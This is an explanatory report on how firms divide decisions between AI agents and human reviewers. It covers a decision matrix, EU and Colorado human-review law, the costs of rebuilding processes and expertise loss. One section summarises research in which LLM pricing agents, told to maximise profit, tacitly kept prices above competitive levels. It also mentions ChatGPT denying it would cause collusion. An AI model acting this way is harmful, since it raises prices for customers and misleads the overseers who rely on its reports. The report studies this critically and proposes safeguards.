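| **Low ambiguity** | **Routine.** The AI acts and a person watches for patterns. *Example: selecting customers for a marketing campaign* | **Consequential.** People set limits in advance, the AI acts within them, and people handle exceptions. *Example: upgrading a customer's plan* |
| **High ambiguity** | **Exploratory.** People and the AI develop ideas together, and people judge the results. *Example: writing campaign content* | **Strategic.** People decide, using the AI's analysis. *Example: balancing demand and capacity in the network* |

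For the swimsuit shop, reordering goggles would be routine, and changing every price on the website overnight would be consequential. Coming up with ideas for the window display would be exploratory, and signing a five-year lease on a second shop would be strategic.

The consequential cell is the most useful part of the scheme because many managers would assume that a high-risk decision always needs a person's approval. One NZ's leaders decided that the company must never give a customer a wrong price, and used this limit to decide which customer requests an AI agent could handle alone. Agents now resolve more than 60% of customer questions in its app. The company concluded that having a person answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it. It also introduces agents to small groups of customers first.

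This fits the error model fairly well. When ambiguity is low, people can write rules that catch many mistakes and overturn few correct decisions, so a rule check works well as the final review. Such rules may not exist when ambiguity is high. Higher risk makes each mistake more harmful, which justifies more review.

However, the matrix leaves out how good the AI and the people are. Two firms with the same decision would put it in the same cell even if one had an expert buyer and the other a trainee. The experiments on hotel reviews and bird photographs showed that such a difference in skill can determine whether a person's final say helps or hurts.

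Interviews can show how executives divide up decisions, but not whether the division works. Sebastian and colleagues did not compare firms that followed the matrix with firms that didn't. They report that One NZ's agent cut the time for selecting customers by 60%, but this measures speed, not decision quality. One NZ also approved the material about itself, and companies are unlikely to volunteer their worst failures.

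Even One NZ's decisions don't fit neatly into the matrix's cells. Its marketing staff still review the customer lists before each campaign, although that decision counts as routine, and the company is gradually automating more of its network management, which counts as strategic. The marketing teams are also developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish, which MIT CISR describes as a move from exploratory to strategic decisions. A firm that classifies its decisions only once will miss such changes.

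### Responsibility and the human touch

Someone also has to answer for a decision when it goes wrong. One NZ requires each agent to have a named business owner, who is accountable for its results, before it starts work. For an agent that reconciles the company's accounts, the owner was the chief financial officer. The owner doesn't have to approve each entry, so a firm can keep a person responsible without giving that person the last word on every decision.

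In other cases, people care who made the decision. Jolly (2026), in *Is This a Job for a Human or AI?*, suggests that leaders ask whether a task is one "whose value is that a *human* does it". Telling a long-serving employee that they are losing their job would be an example, and a lower error rate would not justify giving that conversation to an agent.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but this requirement doesn't apply yet. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, firms that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

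Apart from a special rule for some biometric identification, neither article requires a person to approve every decision. A supervisor who is on the loop and has real power to step in may be enough.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. For uses on the act's list of high-risk systems, they now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. The list includes AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the duties apply from August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. The amendments keep the act's core requirements, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments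 Enter Into Force*.

Ordering swimsuits is not on the list, but the shop would have to prepare for the 2027 date if it used an AI system to rank job applicants.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A firm relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person get human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The European Commission proposed rewording this article in November 2025, so firms should check the version in force.

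A firm can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR simply by having an employee pass on the computer's answer. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. The court held that producing the score can be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

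BCG describes the ruling as a finding that the lender's staff had effectively automated their decisions by routinely following the scores. The court's own reasoning has a similar practical lesson, but it can make the company that supplies the score responsible as well as the firm that uses it.

### Colorado's right to human review

In the United States, Colorado has one of the clearest definitions of human review. Its governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* on May 14, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the law as a replacement for the state's broader AI act. The law covers decisions about people's access to jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care and essential government services. It excludes advertising and product recommendations, and covers prices only where they affect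 access to one of those areas.

Starting January 1, 2027, a person who gets an adverse decision that an automated system materially influenced can ask for "meaningful human review". The firm must provide it "to the extent commercially reasonable", which leaves much open to dispute. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must also consider the relevant primary evidence, know the main factors behind the system's output, and not accept that output by default.

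Colorado's law may take effect before it is enforced. Its detailed rules were still in draft in October 2026, when the attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that such a statement doesn't bind future enforcement. LawFuel, a legal news site, reported in June that a court had paused enforcement during a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. As of November 20, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1 as the start date for both this law and California's rules on automated decisions.

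By default, California gives people the right to opt out of automated decisions. A company doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains.

### Can a rule check count as human review?

A rule check alone can't satisfy any of these duties of human review, however accurate it is, because Colorado's definition requires an individual with the power to override and the EU rules also require a person. Replacing the LLM with a fixed formula doesn't remove these duties either. Colorado's law covers any technology that processes personal data and computes a score or recommendation for a decision about someone, apart from listed exceptions such as calculators, and Article 22 isn't limited to AI.

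A rule check can still support the reviewer by confirming that a loan applicant's income matches the payslip, or by showing which condition the applicant failed. It can also run after the review, as long as it sends doubtful decisions back to the reviewer with a reason instead of overruling them. The reviewer then keeps final authority, and the firm gets some of the benefit of having the more careful check last.

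The law may still require human review where the error model predicts that it would add errors. The conflict is smaller when people have to ask for the review, as in Colorado. Suppose an AI gets 5% of all loan decisions wrong, but 30% of those that applicants appeal, since people with a good case are more likely to complain. A reviewer with the clerk's abilities would raise the error rate from 5% to 7.25% by checking every decision, but would lower it from 30% to 18.5% among appeals. A right to appeal therefore makes better use of such a reviewer than a rule that someone must approve every decision. But it helps only applicants who know they can appeal and do so.

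### When good results for the firm hurt its customers

The wrong decisions discussed so far were bad for the firm or unfair to an individual. A price can also be wrong because it harms everyone who pays it, even if it is excellent for the firm. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two LLM agents set prices for competing firms and found that the agents soon charged more than firms would under competition.

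In each of the 300 rounds of a run, an agent received its product's cost, its own recent sales and profits, and both firms' recent prices. It wrote plans for its next turn and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. Neither agent was told that its competitor was a computer.

In one version of the market, each product costs 10 to make. With prices $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first firm sells

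$$q_1 = 100 \times \frac{\exp[(2-p_1/10)/0.25]}{\exp[(2-p_1/10)/0.25] + \exp[(2-p_2/10)/0.25] + 1}$$

units per round. The 1 at the bottom stands for customers who buy from neither firm. The formula gives these profits:

| Situation | First firm's price | Second firm's price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 14.73 | 14.73 | 223 | 223 |
| One owner controls both firms | 19.25 | 19.25 | 337 | 337 |
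| First firm undercuts | 16.60 | 19.25 | 412 | 200 |

At the competitive price, neither firm can gain by changing its own price alone. At 19.25 both earn much more, but each could earn even more in the next round by undercutting the other. Each may hold back for fear that the other will respond with its own cut and start a price war.

The main experiment used GPT-4 and two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One version told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other reminded it that a lower price than the competitor's usually means more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were substantially higher under the first version, sometimes above what a single owner would charge, and profits came close to a single owner's. A manager could easily write either sentence without thinking about competition law.

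Fish and colleagues then tested whether fear of a price war contributed. They went back to an earlier point in a run, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set the next price. Prices rose by an average of 0.39 on the scale above. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about the same amount. The agents' written plans therefore affected their prices, although only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war.

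The agents also responded to each other's price cuts. When a competitor cut its price by 1, the agent's next price was lower by about 0.10 under the first version of the instructions and by only 0.02 under the second. This is consistent with weak punishment for undercutting, but the evidence about what kept prices high is weaker than the evidence that they were high.

The market in the experiment is much simpler than a real one, and GPT-4 is long out of date. But Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold with GPT-5.2, with random changes in demand, and when the two firms use different pricing agents. A more capable model would not obviously fix the problem, because the high prices served the goal in the model's instructions.

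Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms. These agents never made one, so a regulator might struggle to bring a case, but a firm shouldn't rely on that as a defence. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Asking the model isn't much of a safeguard either, since ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a seller to collude.

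A manager who reviews each price for its effect on profit would see nothing to correct. A better review would cover the agent's instructions and written plans, and include a trial against a copy of the agent in a simulated market where the competitive price is known. The reviewer would also need permission to reject a profitable price. Skill alone may not be enough. Fish and colleagues cite research by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while the others were more inclined to undercut.

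## What does it cost to rebuild processes around AI agents?

A firm that rebuilds a process around an AI agent spends far more on people's time than on model fees, and its chance of recovering the money depends heavily on how often it makes the decision. Rebuilding means changing who does what, in which order and with which data, so that the agent can take part. Both designs require some rebuilding, but most of the cost comes with each decision if the firm relies on human review, and at the start if it builds in domain knowledge.

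### Paying per decision or paying up front

Human review takes staff time on every decision. To build domain knowledge into an agent, experts first have to explain their rules, engineers have to repair data and connect the agent to the firm's systems, and someone has to assemble a test set of cases with known right answers. The firm then pays for upkeep, because policies, products and models change.

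In an invented example, an agent at an online retailer makes 10,000 refund decisions a month, and clerks spend three minutes checking each one. At $60 an hour, each check costs $3, so the retailer spends $30,000 a month on review. It could instead build its refund rules into the system for $400,000, maintain them for $10,000 a month, and have clerks check only the most doubtful tenth of decisions, for $3,000 a month. That would save $17,000 a month, and the retailer would recover the $400,000 in about 24 months.

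With $B$ for the cost of building the system, $V$ for the monthly number of decisions, $r$ for the cost of one review, $s$ for the share that people still review and $M$ for monthly upkeep, the payback time in months is

$$T = \frac{B}{V r (1-s) - M}.$$

Keeping everything else the same and changing only the volume gives very different answers:

| Decisions per month | Cost of reviewing all of them | Monthly saving from the switch | Payback time |
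|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $300 | −$9,730 | Never |
| 5,000 | $15,000 | $3,500 | 9.5 years |
| 10,000 | $30,000 | $17,000 | 24 months |
| 20,000 | $60,000 | $44,000 | 9 months |
| 50,000 | $150,000 | $125,000 | 3 months |

Below about 3,700 decisions a month, the system's upkeep costs more than the reviews it replaces. The swimsuit shop, with perhaps 100 late refunds a month, should keep its clerk. It can still put the returns policy in the agent's prompt, which takes an afternoon.

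The 24-month payback time also depends on some generous assumptions. Doubtful cases take longer to check than easy ones. If each of the remaining 1,000 takes ten minutes, reviewing them costs $10,000 a month and the payback time rises to 40 months. The calculation also ignores mistakes. If the new arrangement lets through one more wrong refund in every hundred decisions, at an average cost of $170, the losses cancel the whole monthly saving. The new arrangement could equally reduce mistakes, since built-in rules may catch some that a tired clerk would miss. The switch could then be worthwhile even where it saves little staff time.

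### Where the effort goes

Firms rarely publish what an agent cost them, but *A Field Guide to Deploying AI Agents in Clinical Practice* (Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail where the effort went for one agent at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Each morning the agent reads clinical notes for signs of harmful side effects from cancer drugs that activate the immune system. It grades what it finds on a standard medical scale, attaches the evidence and passes the result to a person to verify, so it combines the human-in-the-loop and domain-knowledge-in-the-loop designs.

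The team spent less than 20% of its effort on the prompts and the model, and more than 80% on making the agent work in the hospital. These are estimates based on the team's experience and on interviews with 21 people involved in the project, but the details make them believable. The team needed reliably labelled notes before it could measure how good a prompt was. Labelling them took about six months, with two people labelling each note and an oncologist settling their disagreements. Later the agent ran silently for three months while the team checked its alerts without showing them to the wider clinical staff.

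The retailer in the example would need a similar period of labelling and silent running, and would keep paying for full review during it. If this took nine months, the retailer would break even about 33 months after starting work.

The hospital team saved a good deal by asking how fast the agent had to be. It had planned to analyse notes in real time, but the patients only had to enter a research registry within 96 hours, so the team used a database that the hospital already updated every 24 to 36 hours. Earlier projects at the hospital had begun with live data feeds and stalled before they showed any value. A retailer might find that customers will wait until the next morning for a refund decision.

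Mass General Brigham also had a central data warehouse and a secure cloud set-up before the project began, which many firms don't. HIT Consultant, a trade publication on health technology, cites a Microsoft study in which a health system spent several years trying to deploy a scheduling agent and faltered because of its poor data infrastructure. Another health system piloted agents to help specialists plan cancer treatment together, and succeeded only after bringing imaging, pathology and genomic data onto one platform. Microsoft sells data platforms, so it has a reason to stress this cause of failure, but its explanation matches what the Mass General Brigham team found.

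Running the model cost only about $2 per 100 notes, but the work around it continued after launch. Suppliers updated their models monthly, and the team had to rework its software every few months as the tools changed. Every new prompt or model needed new tests, and the team proposed rescoring the agent each week against a fixed set of labelled notes. Given this work, $10,000 a month is a reasonable guess for the retailer's upkeep, since it buys about 167 hours at $60 an hour, or roughly one full-time employee.

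Reviewers can do part of the upkeep while they review. McKinsey's *One year of agentic AI* describes a legal-services firm whose contract-review system logged and categorised every change users made in the document editor. Engineers then used those changes to adjust the prompts and extend the agent's knowledge base. This seems a sensible way to keep up with new case law, but somebody still has to decide whether an edit corrected an error or reflected one lawyer's preference. McKinsey doesn't give any costs for this example.

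The hospital's return on its spending is harder to estimate. Reading charts by hand for research had cost it a six-figure sum each year, but the team had not yet measured how much reviewing time the agent saved. Gallifant and colleagues also warn that freeing 10% of a clinician's time doesn't necessarily cut costs by 10%. The same applies to the retailer, whose 9,000 avoided checks free 450 hours a month, about three full-time jobs. If those hours are spread across 30 clerks, with each gaining 15, the retailer saves money only if it employs fewer people or has other useful work for the clerks.

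### Knowing where to use an agent

A firm can also waste money by rebuilding the wrong process. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) use the term "mapping problem" for the difficulty of finding where and how AI creates value. They tested a cheap remedy on 515 high-growth start-ups.

In *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all the start-ups received credits for using AI models, access to leading models and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their workflows, teams and business models around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. Since both groups had the same tools, any difference in results should come from the ideas about reorganising.

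The start-ups that saw the cases found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower, while their demand for labour did not change. One firm in the programme, which had no technical staff, built a chain of AI steps that classified contracts on offer, checked compliance and priced bids. In ten weeks, the firm's revenue rose from zero to $40,000, from four customers.

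This is the best available evidence that reorganising around AI can raise a firm's revenue. It is a weaker guide to what a typical firm should expect, because revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of start-ups. Average revenue can nearly double even if most firms earn about what they would have earned anyway. Ten weeks is also too short to show whether the new customers stayed.

A start-up also has few old processes to dismantle, so the experiment measures the value of knowing where to use AI but omits much of the cost of changing an established firm. Interviews with 20 video game studios suggest that this cost is large. Wharton's *Beyond Copy and Paste* (2026) sorts the studios into four stages, from staff copying text in and out of a chatbot to small teams of generalists organised around AI. Wharton found that progress stalled at the second stage, where managers try to automate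 whole workflows, because experts' tacit knowledge was hard to extract and employees resisted. Only three studios had reached the last stage, and all three had been AI-based since their founding.

The third stage is cheaper and may be a better target for an existing firm. At this stage, individuals use AI for tasks that used to need another team, and record what they learn in shared documents. One product manager's requests for data failed 70% to 80% of the time at first, but only 5% of the time several months later, as the AI gained more context.

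In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) found that start-ups built around AI had hierarchies half a seniority level flatter than those of other start-ups, with comparable valuations. They attribute much of this difference to building AI into the product a firm sells, beyond adding AI tools to existing work. An established retailer can adopt the same tools fairly easily, but flattening its hierarchy would mean eliminating jobs.

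### The dip before the gains

Established firms may also become less productive before they become more so. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, after the shape of its graph. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for it in US factories, using 2017 and 2021 surveys they designed with the Census Bureau.

They built an index of how much AI each plant used and compared it with total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs, including labour and equipment). A plant one standard deviation higher on the index was 1.33% less productive, after adjusting for its size, industry, other software and management practices. The dip was about 44% for plants whose use of AI depended on whether they had people who understood it.

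The smaller figure is a safer guide to the average plant than the second figure, 44%. McElheran and colleagues obtained the 44% by comparing plants that reported a lack of AI expertise with plants that did not, assuming that such expertise affects productivity only through the use of AI. Having the expertise raised AI use by only about 8%, so the method scales a small gap in productivity up to a large effect. If any of that gap had another cause, the method scales that up too. McElheran and colleagues say that the 44% doesn't describe firms that were ready for AI, and they label the draft preliminary.

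The losses seemed to come from real disruption. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and shed workers. Older plants lost the most, and roughly half of their loss was linked to abandoning management practices that had worked, such as tracking performance against production targets. That part of the loss is avoidable, and a retailer that stops counting wrong refunds because an agent now handles refunds would make much the same mistake.

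Early adopters that survived later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. But the data don't show when the gains overtook the losses, so a firm can't use them to estimate how long its own dip would last.

Other studies have not found this dip. The Dais' *Waiting for takeoff*, a Canadian study of firms that adopted AI in 2020 and 2021, found no significant effect on productivity after one to two years. Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, reports research by Babina and co-authors in which productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster at firms that invested more in AI. The results may differ partly because the teams studied different kinds of firms. McElheran and colleagues note that Babina's earlier work centred on large listed companies, while most of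 the plants in their own study belong to smaller firms without the same advantages.

All the factory data also predate ChatGPT. The AI in those plants inspected products or predicted machine failures. An LLM agent needs no robots and less specialised data, so its dip could well be shallower. But staff still have to learn a new way of working while they keep the old one going, as the hospital did during its silent months.

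### What firms report

Surveys from 2026 suggest that most firms have yet to see much profit from AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Only 37% attributed any effect on their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier, although more organisations were using AI widely. Meanwhile, 80% said AI had made them personally more productive, and half said it helped them make better decisions.

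McKinsey calls 6% of its respondents "high performers", meaning those that attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. Nearly three quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. McKinsey treats redesign as one of the practices that set these organisations apart.

The same numbers are less encouraging for a firm about to redesign. There were only 92 high performers and 1,429 others, so about 67 high performers had redesigned their workflows, as had about 357 of the rest. Only about one in six respondents whose organisations had redesigned were therefore high performers, compared with about 2% of those whose organisations hadn't. But high performers also spent more on AI and had more committed leaders, and either could explain their profits. The profit figures also rely on respondents' own judgements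 of how much AI contributed, and McKinsey earns money by advising firms on redesign.

Respondents also overestimated the savings on staff. In 2025, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. A business case that counts every hour saved as money saved will often overestimate savings too.

A survey of 734 executives by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) suggests a simpler reason for the missing profits: most firms have hardly started. AI use was widespread but shallow. It consisted mainly of subscriptions, and the typical firm had made little accompanying capital investment. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue is probably lagging behind. In an earlier version of the study, Meyer, Sparks and colleagues (2026) found that executives perceived larger productivity gains than were measured, which is a reason to discount the 80% in McKinsey's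 survey.

*Beware the AI Experimentation Trap* cites a much-repeated MIT Media Lab finding that 95% of investments in generative AI had produced no measurable return, and attributes this to scattered pilots with no link to what customers need. A pilot without a measurable return may have failed, or it may have been a cheap subscription whose effects nobody tried to measure. In either case the firm used AI without rebuilding a process, so the result doesn't show that rebuilding fails.

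### Why experts stop helping

Building in domain knowledge takes months of help from experts who already have full-time jobs. The developers who need that help often work in another department and can't order anyone to give it. *AI Experiments Need Domain Experts. Here’s How to Support Them* (Wiesenfeld, Karunakaran and Kellogg, 2026) is based on a two-year study of what happens to these experts at a US academic medical centre and a corporate law firm, called NE Health and LegalCo in the paper.

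NE Health and LegalCo both gave staff a secure place to experiment, some training, and encouragement to build tools that everyone could use. NE Health's experts worked on discharge summaries that patients could understand, and LegalCo's worked on legal research. According to MIT Sloan's *Why some organizations turn AI experiments into business value* (2026), NE Health now has 141 such tools in use. At LegalCo, more than 80% of the experts eventually dropped out, the firm scaled back many of its AI projects, and three tools remain.

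LegalCo's experts took part at first. On top of their normal work, they had to learn by trial and error what the AI could do, go over its output with colleagues in other departments, and adapt their tools whenever the models changed. Many said that none of this counted in their performance reviews or pay, and they gradually stopped doing it.

NE Health gave its experts ongoing workshops, technical help, shared guides for scoring a tool's output, a formal way to screen for risk, and support in connecting tools to existing systems. It also made AI work part of people's jobs, so it counted towards evaluations and promotion. The researchers found no meaningful difference between the two organisations in technology, regulation or how well AI suited the problem.

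Two organisations are too few to show which kind of support mattered most, or to rule out some other difference between a hospital and a law firm. The number of tools also doesn't measure their value, since three good ones could be worth more than 141 minor ones. Still, the experts' complaint is easy to believe, and a budget can account for it. Suppose the retailer's project needs ten experienced clerks for four hours a week over 48 weeks. At $60 an hour, their time costs $115,200. If the $400,000 budget leaves that out, as a budget for software and engineers easily might, the payback time is actually about 30 months. If the retailer doesn't give the clerks those hours, it may get results like LegalCo's.

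### Where the next experts come from

Both designs will need experts for as long as they run, because somebody has to judge doubtful cases and notice when a rule is out of date. AI may make it harder for people to develop that expertise.

Armstrong and Shah's *Humans in the Loop* (MIT, 2026; not the law article of the same title by Crootof, Kaminski and Price) describes how generative AI was changing jobs at more than twenty companies. Workers were moving from doing tasks to supervising them. For example, some customer service staff now oversee a bot's conversations instead of talking to customers themselves. Armstrong and Shah compare this with earlier automation, which produced well-paid, absorbing jobs in nuclear control rooms and tedious ones beside factory machines. Reviewing refunds could resemble either, depending on whether clerks investigate odd cases or click "approve" all day.

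The MIT group warns in its executive summary of "mental offloading", in which people complete a task with AI but don't retain what they would have learned by doing it themselves. A randomised trial with 573 participants supports this. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants ChatGPT and training in how to use it for data science tasks outside their expertise. Participants with ChatGPT scored higher on all three tasks than those without, but there was no evidence that they could answer technical questions any better on their own afterwards.

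This trial shows that people failed to gain a skill, which is different from experts losing one they already have. The evidence for loss is weaker. Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required. Some of the tools they saw reduced the expertise needed for a task, while others required as much as before or more.

Failing to gain a skill is a problem if the person later has to supervise an agent. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a data science test that a large company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more expertise more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, so they got less done. The study is small, but its pattern resembles the one among the BCG consultants,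 and it means that a firm that rewards only output will favour the people who check least.

Jarrahi (2026), in *What Happens to Domain Expertise as AI Expands Across Domains?*, argues that AI has made answers easier to get but no easier to understand or verify, at a time when the usual routes to expertise may be weakening. The retailer's new system shows how those routes could weaken. New clerks used to learn on the 9,000 easy refunds. Once the agent handles those by itself, beginners are left with only the 1,000 cases that are too doubtful for the agent to handle alone.

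Keeping some of the easy work for training would not cost much. If trainees decided 500 routine refunds a month before seeing the agent's answer, at a cost of $3 per decision, the payback time would rise from about 24 months to 26, not counting mentors' time. The retailer would also get a steady sample of independent decisions for checking the agent. The MIT group likewise advises firms to preserve teamwork for mentoring, even where AI lets one person do a whole team's work.

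### Will cheaper models and better agents make redesign unnecessary?

A firm might reasonably ask why it should spend $400,000 now if AI will soon be much cheaper and much better. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, puts the quarterly fall at about 47%. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost less than $8 in a year.

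This hardly affects the retailer, because model fees are a small part of its costs. If a refund decision costs as much as one of the hospital's notes, 10,000 of them cost $200 a month. A 13-fold fall in fees would save about $185 a month and shorten the payback time by about a week.

Firms that use AI more heavily have more to gain from lower prices, but so far many have responded to lower prices by using more AI. About a fifth of the respondents to McKinsey's survey said that running costs had limited their use of AI. Michael Chui of McKinsey explains that firms' use of tokens, the small pieces of text that suppliers charge for, has grown faster than the price per token has fallen. Roodman's figure also applies to a fixed level of performance. A firm that always moves to the newest model gets better work for its money, but its bill may not fall.

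Better agents could matter more than cheaper ones because they can do some of the redesign themselves. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had decided against buying a piece of software because they could build it with AI coding tools. If such tools halved the cost of the retailer's system to $200,000, the payback time would fall to about 12 months. The hospital team finished its interviews in August 2025, and a current agent could probably write much of the software that connected the team's data.

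But an agent can't take over all of the work. It can draft labels for a test set, but if nobody checks them, the test only measures how consistent the agent is. It also can't decide how generous the retailer wants to be, or who will be responsible for a wrong refund. As engineering gets cheaper, these tasks will probably make up a larger share of a smaller total cost.

Each year of delay costs the retailer $204,000 in lost savings, so it should wait a year only if it expects the cost of building to fall by more than half. The cost of the software could well fall that much, but the cost of the experts' time is much less likely to. At 5,000 decisions a month, a year's delay costs only $42,000, so waiting makes far more sense.

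A competitor may also move first. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models an economy in which people and AIs with different abilities sort themselves into competing firms. In the model, a firm of people with complementary skills can do better than AI even when AI is more capable than the average person. Employment changes gradually while AI replaces people inside mixed firms, but suddenly if AI-based firms outcompete the human ones. In that case, better agents would put the old firms out of business, including those that had put off a redesign to wait for them. The model is theoretical and can't predict whether a particular retailer can safely wait a year.
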